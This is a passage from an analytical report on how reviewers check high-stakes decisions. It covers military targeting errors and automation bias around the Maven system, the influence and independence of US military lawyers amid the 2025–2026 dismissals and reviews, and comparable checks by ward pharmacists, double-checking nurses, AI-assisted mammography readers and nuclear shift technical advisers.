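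Another possibility is that people relied on Maven for a check it did not make. Some staff reportedly expected the system to flag stale data. If so, they will have taken the absence of an alert to mean the data was current, much as the students in Cymek's circuit-board experiment seem to have relied on the robot. This kind of automation bias is hard to notice because it involves skipping a check rather than accepting a wrong recommendation.

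Palantir has denied that its software was to blame, and later changed it. The changes do not prove that the earlier version failed, since a company may add a safeguard after a disaster even if no customer had asked for one. The reported expectation also seems to conflict with CNN's account, in which the databases gave warnings and commanders bypassed them. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in MIDB and MARS but not on the screens where other staff approved targets. That is a guess, but the unpublished report ought to contain this kind of detail. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were at fault, according to the *Oman Observer*'s reprint, but no public document gives their conclusion.

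Many of the people quoted have an interest in one answer. Officials who blame old data are defending a system that the Pentagon is expanding. Bryant lost colleagues and a programme he believed in. The main critic of automatic targeting quoted by Livingstone develops drones for a Ukrainian company. Jack Shanahan, a retired general, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. That puts the responsibility on the people who used the data, although Shanahan led Project Maven and might have been expected to defend it, or at least to blame the data. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion in legal terms, calling the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

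On present evidence, poor record-keeping caused the school to be listed as a naval building, and the error still mattered in February because of a decision not to check old entries. Whether AI contributed is unproven. If it did, it was probably through the pace of the campaign or misplaced confidence, since nothing published so far shows that a model classified the school as a base.

Some targeting experts want more automation as a result. The Decoder reports that software could compare every entry with a public service such as Google Maps and send the mismatches to a person. This would bring in information from outside the folder for thousands of targets at once. But if CNN's sources are right, there were already alerts at Minab, and commanders went ahead anyway. A new alert would be more useful if the software held the target until an analyst entered the date of a recent image or a commander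 overrode the hold under their own name. Someone would still have to investigate each mismatch, and Shanahan, who calls targeting a moribund career field, recalls that he could barely find people to do the work in 2017.

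## Deference and independence in the accounts of military lawyers

A lawyer who finds an error can prevent it only if the commander takes the advice seriously. Official records rarely show how much weight a commander gave to a lawyer's view, so most of the evidence comes from the lawyers themselves. The geographer Craig Jones spent several years interviewing them, on and off military bases, in the Middle East, Europe and North America. In an essay about this research, he reports more than 50 interviews with US and Israeli military lawyers. He gave the Lieber Institute a total of more than 60, which also includes interviews with commanders and other personnel.

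### Influence without authority

One lawyer told Jones that his advice seemed to have an "almost divine power", which could make commanders hesitate or act against their intuition. Another felt like "the sole remaining impediment to a sentence of death". A senior US Air Force lawyer felt "more like a chaplain than a lawyer", because commanders came to him for moral absolution as well as legal advice. A fourth thought legal support was vital in getting people to kill on behalf of the state.

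These lawyers evidently had more influence than their formal role gives them, but the commander decides how much a lawyer takes part. Some commanders keep their legal adviser beside them around the clock, while others prefer to reach one by pager. Many lawyers told Jones that they had to get along with the commander and staff and take the initiative, for example by asking to sit in on meetings. Commanders often told lawyers who gave unwelcome advice to "stay in their lane".

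Jones also describes a strike in Afghanistan that a commander ordered against legal advice. The lawyer said he had made it "crystal clear" that the strike should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians. These details resemble those of the Uruzgan strike. If it is the same case, the investigation file suggests instead that the lawyer persuaded his own commander, but the advice never reached the officer who cleared the helicopters to fire. Lawyers may sincerely believe that a commander ignored their advice when the commander never heard it.

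The interviews show that such experiences occur but not how common they are, because Jones quotes individuals in these two articles without reporting how many others agreed with them. Lawyers may also best remember the occasions when their advice seemed to matter.

Huntley, the former Navy judge advocate quoted earlier, describes a strike cell in which the lawyer mostly asks analysts and weapons staff to explain their reasoning. But Jones's interviewees often describe the last moments before a strike, when the commander wants a yes or a no. Both accounts could be accurate. A lawyer who has followed the planning all day can suggest a smaller bomb or a later strike time and may never need to object, while one who has just got out of bed can do little more than say yes or no.

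Huntley also seems to think that commanders influence their staff more than lawyers influence commanders. In Huntley's view, the most effective way to reduce civilian casualties would arguably be to make this reduction an explicit objective of every operation, because the staff will care about whatever the commander cares about.

### Restraint, permission and delay

It is hard to tell from these accounts whether deference to lawyers reduces harm. A lawyer who makes a commander act against an intuition may prevent a mistake or cause one, depending on whether the intuition was right. A commander who feels absolved by a lawyer's approval may also go through with a strike he would otherwise have called off. People who study or work with military lawyers therefore disagree about whether legal advice restrains force, licenses it or makes commanders too cautious.

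*Legitimate Targets?*, Dill's book about law and US air warfare, offers two questions that help test such claims. The first is whether the law changes what forces do, compared with what their interests and moral beliefs would have led them to do anyway (*behavioural relevance*). The second is whether any change leads to conduct that people consider acceptable (*normative success*). The United States bombed North Vietnam largely without considering the law of war, but by the 2003 invasion of Iraq it subjected its air operations to thorough legal review. Dill starts from the puzzle that critics still condemned the harm to civilians in Iraq. Either US forces were breaking the law despite their lawyers, or the law permits more harm than the public accepts.

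The argument that military lawyers restrain the use of force rests mainly on examples, such as Captain Cowan's advice against the Uruzgan strike. Huntley also believes that having more judge advocates, and more training in the law of war, helped US forces follow the law. These are good reasons to think legal advice sometimes changes decisions, but they do not show how often. The casualty figures from Afghanistan cannot show this either, because the rules and the commanders' priorities also changed.

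The licensing argument is that a legal opinion can replace a commander's own judgement. The earlier model, with 20 wrong strikes among 1,000 proposals, shows how this could do harm. Suppose that a commander without a lawyer would reject eight of the 20 because of doubts or scruples (an invented figure), so that 12 would go ahead. A lawyer who can see a quarter of the errors and catches 60 per cent of those would reduce the 12 to about ten if the commander remained just as careful. If the commander relied entirely on the lawyer, 17 would go ahead, more than with no lawyer. Total reliance would still be an improvement if the lawyer could see every error, because only eight would then go ahead. The danger is therefore greatest when a lawyer approves a folder that contains little sign of what is wrong.

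Doyle Hodges, a Navy veteran and dean at the Naval War College, makes a broader version of this argument in *The Rise of US Military Legalism* (2026). *Legal-ism Mission Creep*, a review of the book by the Army lawyer Matthew Forst (2026), quotes its definition of *military legalism* as "privileging legal reasoning rather than traditional professional judgment" in justifying the use of force. An officer in the older tradition would ask whether an attack was necessary, humane and honourable, whereas a legalistic one asks whether it fits a category that the rules allow.

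Hodges describes two signs of this habit. One is *rule formalism*, parsing a rule's text to reach a result that may contradict its purpose. Staff in the war against Islamic State seem to have done this when they reclassified a house with children on its roof as a weapons factory. The other is *advocacy*, when an officer argues for a conclusion as a lawyer would for a client instead of giving balanced professional advice.

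The evidence that legalism is widespread is weaker than the definition. Hodges points to the growing number of judge advocates, their greater involvement in operations, and more legal writing and teaching in the armed forces. But more legal work does not show how commanders reason, and Forst notes that the figures rely heavily on a 2007 survey that covered only Navy lawyers. Forst still finds the thesis convincing after advising commanders in Iraq.

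One of Hodges's own cases suggests that legalism does not depend on lawyers. No lawyers deployed with the US Marines on the ground in Beirut in the early 1980s, yet commanders who were reluctant to use force justified their restraint by parsing the rules on self-defence. Hodges suspects that they had absorbed legal habits of thought, though he accepts that ordinary professional ethics could explain their restraint equally well. In Iraq in 2003 and 2004, creative readings of self-defence let forces skip the full targeting analysis. Critics later alleged that the unit that called in the Baghuz strike did the same. A legal label helped these units avoid review, so a lawyer with the standing to question it might have been a remedy. The licensing argument is therefore a stronger objection to treating a rule as sufficient than to involving a lawyer. Hodges thinks legalism does most damage when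 it displaces professional ethics instead of adding to them, and he does not consider it inherently bad.

Other critics think that lawyers make commanders too cautious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* quotes David French, a former Army lawyer, who wrote in 2015 that the rules had taken combat decisions from experienced warriors and given them to "far less experienced lawyers". (A TJAG is The Judge Advocate General, the top lawyer in the Army, Navy or Air Force.) The magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification* reports that Pete Hegseth, now the defence secretary, argued in a 2024 book that military lawyers had held back US troops.

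Much of this complaint concerns the rules of engagement, which commanders and civilian leaders decide. Charles Dunlap, a former deputy judge advocate general of the Air Force, stresses that lawyers only advise on them. If a lawyer objects to a strike because it breaks a strict rule, the leaders who set the rule chose that caution. French later acknowledged that dismissing military lawyers does not change the rules but can make the advice worse.

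Lawyers could still cause undue caution by misreading the rules or taking too long. Nobody appears to have published a count of sound strikes that a lawyer delayed or stopped. Jones's interviews contain evidence on both sides. Some lawyers had to answer a pager in the middle of the night, which must have taken time, but in Baghdad the whole approval sometimes took seconds. Advice can also remove caution. After Vietnam, lawyers told commanders that they were allowed to do things they had assumed were illegal.

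The same lawyer could have all three effects in a single week. A headquarters could measure them by asking commanders to write down a provisional decision before hearing the lawyer, as participants did in some of the experiments with AI advice. It could then check which decisions changed and, where the facts later emerged, whether the changes were improvements.

### Who rates the lawyer

Lawyers who read the same law can reach opposite conclusions, and one possible reason is who they work for. After the attacks of September 2001, military lawyers warned against interrogation methods that officials later recognised as torture, while lawyers at the Justice Department and the Pentagon wrote opinions permitting those methods. Supporters of the military lawyers, including Senator Lindsey Graham, a former Air Force lawyer, argued that the military lawyers' advice was not reaching the highest levels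 of government. As a result, the Judge Advocates General (TJAGs) rose from two-star to three-star rank.

Further down the ranks, the commander a lawyer advises has a large say in the lawyer's career. Two people assess a US Army officer. A *rater* evaluates performance, and a *senior rater* judges potential. Captain Zach Cohen explains in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* that when a lawyer advises a unit on operations, the rater is a more senior lawyer but the senior rater is the unit's commander. The senior rater's grade carries the most weight with promotion boards, and the Army forces out officers whose grades are too low.

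Cohen illustrates the conflict with a fictional scene. A lawyer four months into a deployment wakes to a pager and runs to the operations centre, where the commander points to a man on a screen and asks, "Can I kill him?" More than 100 people have worked to find him. The lawyer thinks the man is too close to a building for a lawful strike, but could justify a yes with a little creativity. That answer would please everyone in the room and might help at the lawyer's next evaluation. The scene draws on Cohen's own observations and on a 2021 essay by Eric Liddick, an Army lawyer who recalled that commanders demanded that their lawyers find a way to say yes.

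Fear of a bad evaluation could plausibly make a lawyer less willing to object, but Cohen gives no figures on whether lawyers who object get worse grades or fewer promotions. Much of his evidence about evaluations comes from critics of Army promotions in general, and he wrote the article as a law student, after serving as an engineer officer.

Cohen proposes that only legal superiors, not commanders, evaluate lawyers who advise on operations. The Army already rates its military judges separately. Since President Biden signed an order in 2023, independent military prosecutors, rather than commanders, have decided whether to bring charges for rape, murder and certain other serious crimes. In companies, about half of compliance officers report to the board rather than the chief executive.

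The reform might make lawyers object too readily, because they would answer only to legal superiors, who by Cohen's account prefer risk-averse advice. It would also leave commanders in control of access. Jones's interviewees had to get along with people to be in the room at all, and a commander who could no longer give an unwelcome lawyer a poor evaluation could still keep that lawyer out of the room, reachable only by pager. A rule requiring commanders to consult a lawyer before certain strikes would address that problem more directly than changing who evaluates lawyers.

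Commanders also choose the most senior military lawyers. Richard Harding, a former Judge Advocate General (TJAG) of the Air Force, told *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that non-lawyers make up more than 90 per cent of the board that selects a TJAG. He was responding to Hegseth's suggestion that TJAGs had in effect been "chosen by each other". US law forbids anyone in the Defense Department to interfere with a TJAG's independent legal advice, but it did not prevent Hegseth from replacing TJAGs.

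### The dismissals of 2025

In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. The Navy's top lawyer had retired a few weeks earlier, which left all three posts vacant. Some reports count three dismissals. Hegseth said he wanted lawyers who give sound constitutional advice and do not act as "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". He also said their successors would have two stars instead of three.

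Former military lawyers disagreed about the dismissals. Dunlap wrote that an administration is entitled to leaders who will carry out its policies, as long as the policies are legal. Harding saw no reasonable explanation for the dismissals and concluded that the lawyers had been in the way of something Hegseth wanted to do. Harding also expected two-star officers to miss important meetings. Steven Lepper, another former deputy TJAG of the Air Force, feared that commanders would now have a reason to stop listening to their lawyers.

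The practical disruption is better documented. The Air Force post was still vacant nine months later. A lawyer told Defense One (2025) that the vacancy made long-term planning difficult, because the TJAG decides on assignments, and hurt morale and retention throughout the corps. The claim about morale is one person's view, and the lawyer's account concerns staffing rather than the content of legal advice.

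### The strikes on boats

The first reports of what happened to individual lawyers' advice concerned a campaign of strikes on boats that the administration said were carrying drugs. The first strike, on 2 September 2025, killed 11 people. Later that month, Maurer (2025) argued in *Are Military Lawyers Being Sidelined?* that military lawyers would probably have advised against the strike. Maurer inferred this from the law and did not report what any lawyer had advised.

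NBC News then reported that a lawyer had objected. According to Common Dreams' summary of the report, Colonel Paul Meagher, the senior lawyer at US Southern Command, raised legal concerns in August, before the strikes began, and officials pushed him aside. NBC's sources, two senior congressional aides and a former senior official, said other military lawyers had also raised concerns.

An anonymous administration official gave *The Washington Post* a different account, saying there had been no dissent among Pentagon lawyers. But the same article reported that government lawyers who raised concerns later lost their posts, as Just Security points out in an analysis of the lawyers' professional duties. Officials may have moved them for other reasons, so the sequence alone does not prove they were punished.

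Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, offered a different defence, telling reporters that hundreds of staff had watched the operation and that "dozens of them were lawyers" (Fox News). Those lawyers could have been present and still had little influence. *Just Security* asks whether officials instructed military lawyers to answer only specific questions and to treat the stated facts, or the legality of everything else, as settled. An opinion article by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that an executive order requires military lawyers to follow the Justice Department's legal opinion on the strikes.

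If either account is right, a lawyer in the command centre could have seen the whole operation on a screen and still had no chance to question its legal basis. Telling a reviewer to treat a question as settled has much the same effect as hiding the evidence, because the reviewer cannot act on what they see.

The first strike also shows how little can be learned from the fact that a lawyer was present. The strike left survivors in the water, and US forces then killed them in a second attack. A spokeswoman for Special Operations Command told The Intercept (2025) that the commander, Admiral Bradley, "sought advice from his lawyer and then made a decision". The command would not disclose the advice. The lawyer may have approved the second attack, objected to it or set out the options, so the episode could show licence, failed restraint or neither. Judging whether legal review worked would require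 knowing what the lawyer advised and when.

### The reviews of 2026

On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Hegseth ordered a "ruthless" review of the armed forces' legal offices. He told the services to examine how they divided work between military lawyers and the civilian lawyers under each service's general counsel, a political appointee. In a statement quoted by Stars and Stripes (2026), he complained that legal offices had become bloated and had pulled judge advocates away from advising commanders in places "where seconds and minutes count". Unlike the complaint about roadblocks, this one implies that commanders need more legal advice in operations.

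The Department of War's order, *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), is milder than the video in which Hegseth announced it. It would leave the law of war and advice on operations with military lawyers, and move business law, most contracts and similar work to civilians. It requires every recommendation to preserve the TJAGs' legal independence. It also allows the services to propose TJAGs for three-star rank again, which seems to reverse part of what Hegseth announced the year before.

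Another clause requires rating chains to reflect the TJAGs' or general counsels' control over their lawyers' legal work. This could move the Army towards Cohen's reform, although the order does not specify whether commanders would remain senior raters. The independence of a lawyer in a strike cell would also depend more on that of the TJAG, whom the defence secretary had shown he could replace.

Critics doubted the stated reasons for Hegseth's review of military legal offices. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* quotes an anonymous insider who suspected the aim was to move legal decisions to political appointees. An attorney interviewed in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) thought senior leaders wanted more "yes men" and that the services might propose a much smaller corps. But Aaron Brynildson, a law professor and former judge advocate,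 agreed with Hegseth that military lawyers sometimes do work better suited to civilians. He hoped the services would keep the same number of lawyers and place them closer to commanders.

Available figures show that the Air Force and Navy had gained uniformed lawyers before the review. In late 2025 the Air Force had 1,236, nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy had about 1,030, up from about 1,000. But civilian staff had left, and the Navy's fell from about 700 to 550. The administration had also approved lending more than 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department to serve as immigration judges, and had assigned dozens more as prosecutors. Hegseth approved these assignments, which makes it harder to accept his complaint that civilian work was keeping lawyers away from commanders.

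Congress has not settled the matter. In June 2026, Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited such assignments, according to *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026). Two weeks later, *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) reported on a Senate measure that would require an investigation into the assignments.

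On 8 May Hegseth ordered another review, this time by a standing panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* describes the unpublished order. The panel is to examine the whole military legal system and issue interim reports instead of a single final one. Hegseth wrote that the review aimed to cut bureaucracy and improve training and advice, and was "not about diminishing the essential role" of legal experts.

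Critics of Hegseth's review of the military legal system objected that he had shut down an independent body, the Military Justice Review Panel, the year before. The panel had 13 members and reported to Congress. Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026) notes that the panel had delivered a 238-page review at the end of 2024, and that nobody knows what became of its recommendations. But the panel's job was to assess the military's criminal code, so closing it removed a check on courts-martial more than on advice about strikes.

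Neither review has produced public results. The services had 45 days to report on the March order and six months, until September, to carry out any changes. At least one service submitted a plan in April. After the 45 days had passed, Just Security's *The Armed Forces Need the Military Justice Review Panel* found that the Pentagon had published nothing. In early November the department was still calling a review of the legal system "forthcoming", judging by the headline of its news story *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (Semblen, 2026).

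### Effects on legal advice

The dismissals, the vacancies and the orders for the reviews are documented, but no public document appears to show that they led a legal adviser to withhold or soften advice on a particular strike. Lepper told *Defense One* that serving lawyers say they are not consulted on the legal opinions behind the Iran war and the boat strikes, and receive them ready to implement. This account is second-hand and comes from a prominent critic of the administration. It also concerns whether the campaigns were legal at all, and lawyers who had no part in that decision could still have checked individual targets.

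Early departures are similarly hard to interpret. In July 2026 Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that he would retire nearly a year before his term was due to end. He told ProPublica's Raquel Rutledge that he was leaving for personal reasons, after two years of living apart from his wife. Current and former officials saw his departure as part of a worrying pattern of senior officers leaving under Hegseth. That pattern exists, but it does not show why Widmar left.

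*At Hearing, Warren Blasts Pentagon For Sidelining Military Lawyers, Endangering Civilians* (2026), published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, includes the transcript of a hearing in March. Warren argued that lawyers cannot give their best advice if they fear for their jobs, and proposed that nobody should be able to remove them without cause. General Gregory Guillot, who leads US Northern Command, replied that he had seen no evidence of lawyers being sidelined in his command. He said his lawyer attended all the command's regular meetings and was sitting behind him as he spoke. This shows that the lawyer had access, but a lawyer who had begun to withhold objections could also have attended. Guillot's testimony also covers only Northern Command, which was not running either the boat strikes or the war with Iran.

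## Embedded reviewers in medicine and nuclear power

Senior officers can show that a lawyer attends their meetings, but not how many mistakes the lawyer prevents. Hospitals can come much closer to measuring how many mistakes their reviewers prevent, because they keep records on every patient and can compare wards with and without a reviewer. The nuclear industry has also placed an adviser beside the people in charge, and researchers have tested that arrangement in simulators.

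### Pharmacists on the ward round

Traditionally, a hospital doctor orders a drug and a pharmacist checks the order later, often knowing little about the patient. *Pharmacist participation on physician rounds and adverse drug events* (Leape et al., 1999) measured what happened when a senior pharmacist joined the doctors of an intensive care unit on their rounds, as they visited each patient and decided on treatment. The pharmacist also stayed on the unit in the morning to answer questions and was on call for the rest of the day.

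The researchers counted *preventable adverse drug events*, in this case injuries caused by mistakes in ordering drugs. They searched the records of randomly chosen patients from before and after the change. They did the same for a coronary care unit in the same hospital, which did not get a pharmacist on its rounds.

| Preventable injuries from ordering errors, per 1,000 patient-days | Before (1993) | After (1994–95) |
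|---|---|---|
| Intensive care unit, where a pharmacist joined the rounds | 10.4 | 3.5 |
| Coronary care unit, where nothing changed | 10.9 | 12.4 |

The rate fell by two-thirds in intensive care and rose slightly in the other unit, so a hospital-wide improvement cannot explain the fall. But the choice of which unit got the pharmacist was not random, and 14 months separated the two periods, so something else may have changed in intensive care. Leape and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied one unit in one teaching hospital, and that success depended on the personalities involved.

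Later studies mostly report similar results. *Study confirms importance of hands-on patient care* (2003) reports 78 per cent fewer preventable drug injuries when pharmacists joined rounds on general wards in Detroit. However, the ward with a pharmacist on rounds had two pharmacy staff and the comparison ward had one, which may explain part of the difference. *On-ward participation of a hospital pharmacist in a Dutch intensive care unit* (Klopotowska, Kuiper and colleagues, 2010) found that the practice also reduced prescribing errors and related harm in the Netherlands, where hospital pharmacists had no established role on the ward.

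*A new approach on assessing clinical pharmacists' impact on prescribing errors* is the most useful study for targeting because it separates checking medication orders from attending rounds. A pharmacist in a surgical intensive care unit at first only reviewed patients' medication, and later also joined the rounds on workdays.

| Period | Drugs monitored | Prescribing errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
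| No pharmacist review | 11,755 | 1,660 | 14.1% |
| Pharmacist reviews medication | 12,135 | 622 | 5.1% |
| Pharmacist also joins rounds | 12,329 | 401 | 3.3% |

Most of the improvement came with the pharmacist's review. The remaining errors fell by about a third after the pharmacist began attending rounds, but the rounds may not explain all of that drop. Errors had already fallen from 348 to 274 between the two halves of the review period, as doctors learned from the pharmacist, and might have kept falling without the rounds.

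The evidence that pharmacists reduce errors is stronger than any single estimate of the size of the reduction, which is hard to compare across hospitals. The surgical unit recorded 1,986 prescribing errors per 1,000 patient-days, about ten times the rate Klopotowska's team recorded, probably because the studies defined and counted errors differently. *Understanding Medication Errors in Intensive Care Settings and Operating Rooms*, a systematic review, covers more recent pharmacist studies, but one of them may have missed some errors and another did not assign patients at random.

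### Why doctors accept the advice

Doctors accepted 362 of the 366 recommendations that Leape's pharmacist made, partly because the pharmacist knew things they didn't. Leape's team had earlier found that prescribing errors mostly happened because doctors lacked essential information about the drug or the patient when they wrote the order. Leape told Harvard University (2000) that doctors spend 5 per cent of their time thinking about drugs, and called pharmacists the most underused resource in a hospital.

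Timing probably mattered too. A pharmacist on the round can mention a drug interaction or suggest a lower dose before the doctor has committed to anything, so agreeing doesn't delay or embarrass the doctor. The pharmacist also usually offers another way to treat the patient, whereas a lawyer who says no may leave a commander with no way to achieve the aim.

Doctors seem more likely to accept pharmacists' advice when it is given in person. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a systematic review, describes a hospital in Taiwan where doctors accepted 89 per cent of pharmacists' face-to-face recommendations, compared with 65 per cent when the hospital had relied on written ones. Pharmacists may also give better advice after hearing the discussion on rounds. *The roles and patterns of critical care pharmacists* argues that they need to attend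 rounds to learn a patient's full treatment and its goals.

Leape's result is more convincing than a high acceptance rate alone, because injuries also fell. A pharmacist who wanted to stay popular could achieve a high acceptance rate by raising only the points that doctors were sure to accept. The pharmacist in Leape's study also had to earn doctors' acceptance by overcoming their suspicion that pharmacists care mainly about costs, and had to do so repeatedly because new doctors arrived every few weeks.

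Besides reviewing individual orders, the pharmacist identified 12 faults in the pharmacy's own systems during the study and six drug injuries that would probably have gone unnoticed. None of this needed extra staff, because the pharmacist had previously spent the same hours correcting orders after doctors had sent them. Leape's team estimated that the change prevented 58 injuries in 1995 and saved about $270,000.

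Software can do part of this job. Leape's team cited evidence that computerised ordering cut serious medication errors by more than half, and they recommended pharmacists partly because most hospitals did not yet have such systems.

### A second nurse checking the first

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. Unlike the pharmacist, the second nurse has much the same training as the first and looks at the same chart and label.

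Evidence for double-checking is limited. A systematic review of research up to October 2018 found 13 studies, only three of which were of good quality. Two of those three tested whether double-checking reduced errors. One found an association with fewer errors, and the other found no significant effect. No study measured harm to patients.

An older trial did find a benefit. According to *Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 without it. Preventing one error therefore takes about 1,160 double checks, and the researchers questioned whether so small an effect mattered. The trial relied on patient charts and incident reports, which miss most errors, so the true benefit could be larger.

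Westbrook and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, avoided that problem by watching nurses at work. They observed 298 nurses caring for more than 1,500 children in hospital, according to *Let me double check. Or, maybe, let me not…*, a summary by PCHSS, the Australian research centre where Westbrook works. Their findings led them to question whether, when and how double-checking policies make patients safer.

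A repeated check may add little, partly because it often isn't independent. If the first nurse says "five millilitres, agreed?", the second is likely to see five millilitres. Researchers call this a *primed* check. In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, those who checked independently found planted errors more often than those whose partner had primed them. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* notes that a signature in the record does not show whether a check was primed or independent. It also lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the reasons nurses skip the check.

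Even an independent check cannot catch some mistakes. If a doctor orders ten times the right dose, two nurses who compare the syringe with the order will both find that it matches. Detecting this shared-source error requires someone who knows what the dose should be. Double-checking also spreads responsibility between two people, so each may rely on the other, as Sagan's guards might.

In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which works to prevent drug errors, accepts that good studies are lacking but still recommends independent double checks if hospitals use them judiciously. A check that seldom finds anything may still be justified if it prevents a rare fatal mix-up, a benefit that studies of ordinary errors would not detect.

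The comparison with pharmacists is also imperfect. Pharmacists on rounds mainly catch errors in choosing a drug or dose, while nurses' checks address errors in giving it, and most pharmacist studies have weak designs too. But the contrast fits the earlier theory, because the pharmacist adds new information while the order is still easy to change, whereas the second nurse usually just rechecks the same information.

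### When a second radiologist reads the scan

Many European breast screening programmes have long had two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, to find more cancers without recalling too many healthy women for tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that this means interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, while programmes are short of radiologists.

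The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need two readers. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports results for nearly 106,000 women, who were randomly assigned to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored below 10, and two read the 7 per cent that scored 10. Radiologists saw the score from the start but were told to turn on the software's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of each reading.

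Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). To measure how many cancers screening had missed, they counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

| | With AI | Two radiologists for every scan |
|---|---|---|
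| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled for tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Neither recalls nor false alarms rose significantly. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on this measure. Finding more cancers can be harmful if many would never have caused illness. Hernström's team found no increase in the least aggressive early type, though some of the additional cases were intermediate risk.

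Removing the second radiologist from more than nine in ten scans therefore did no detectable harm. The trial changed the number of readers and the information they had at the same time, so it does not show whether the second radiologist had been adding little or the software was now doing the same work.

Many people in the laboratory experiments simply deferred to the software, but the radiologists did not. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest-risk 1 per cent unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, yet they recalled only 39 per cent of that group. Most had more than five years' experience, and they could learn from their mistakes because tests soon showed which of the recalled women had cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the gain in detection was not yet statistically significant among the first 80,000 women. Hernström's team suggests that the gain may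 have been larger in the full trial because radiologists learned to work with the software and trusted it more as test results came back.

The researchers deliberately showed radiologists the score first, partly to offset the low-prevalence effect mentioned earlier. A reader who knows a scan is high-risk should look harder, and one who knows it is low-risk should be less likely to raise a false alarm. This order seems to conflict with the advice that reviewers should judge before they see the machine's answer, but the radiologists did not see the marks, which point to a specific answer, until later.

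Other programmes have kept the AI separate. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a scan to joint discussion even if neither had flagged it. This arrangement also improved on conventional reading. Hernström's team cites two studies in which detection rose by only 4 to 5 per cent when AI joined a single reader, and suggests that MASAI's larger gain may come from different software or from showing radiologists the AI's information while they read.

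Larger programmes without random assignment report similar gains. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives these figures for Germany, where the study covered 463,094 women, and Denmark:

| | Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | With AI | Effect on recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.7 | 6.7 | Almost none |
| Denmark | 7.0 | 8.2 | About a fifth fewer |

Recalls have risen in some programmes and fallen in others. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, attributes this to where a programme sets the threshold for a second reading and how it settles disagreements, rather than to the algorithm. It similarly attributes the amount of reading saved to the programme's choice of threshold, so MASAI's 44 per cent saving is not a fixed property of the software.

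### The shift technical adviser

Nuclear power offers a closer parallel to the legal adviser in a strike cell. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to *An Explorative Study of Nuclear Operators' Perception of Groupthink* (Kaarstad, Mc Donald and Odéen, 2024), the operators probably showed confirmation bias, like the staff who followed Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul.

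That September, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 1979) told plants to provide a *shift technical adviser*, someone with engineering competence who would be on site to help the crew. The adviser would assess what was happening during an accident and study operating experience for lessons. The NRC considered this the best short-term way to supply that expertise, but allowed plants to propose alternatives.

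*The Operator Feedback Workshop*, by McGuire, Walsh and Boegel, describes three meetings in 1981 and 1982 with 60 staff from the utilities that ran the plants. Participants often said advisers were of limited value because they lacked operating experience, had limited authority and had too little responsibility to justify a separate job. Participants saw a use for an engineer with strong operating experience, but did not think an engineering degree was essential. Some crews would have preferred another senior operator.

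An early experiment gave the critics some support. In *Simulator experiments* (1984), 16 two-person crews dealt with four simulated emergencies. Eight of the crews had an adviser, but this had no significant effect on team performance. With so few crews, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

According to the NRC's *Issue 134*, the agency then issued a policy statement in October 1985 that allowed a senior operator with suitable qualifications, such as a degree in engineering technology or physical science, to serve as the adviser as well. This answered the complaints about experience and authority, but a senior operator who is helping to run the plant is less free to question how the crew is running it. The NRC's *Issue 175* acknowledges that occasional later events raised doubts about whether shifts had enough people and divided tasks sensibly, though the regulator found too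 little basis for new general rules. The NRC's *Conduct of Operations*, a later training manual, still lists the adviser among the members of a shift.

Guidance and research differ on how closely an adviser should work with the crew. According to a US Department of Energy standard (DOE, 1993), dedicated advisers are most effective when they regularly work with the same crew, because they know the state of the plant and have more credibility. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) reports that in a control-room simulator in Norway, the adviser helped in some circumstances but did not improve the crew's general performance. A plausible reason is that the supervisor gave the adviser tasks, making him another member of the team instead of an independent check on it.

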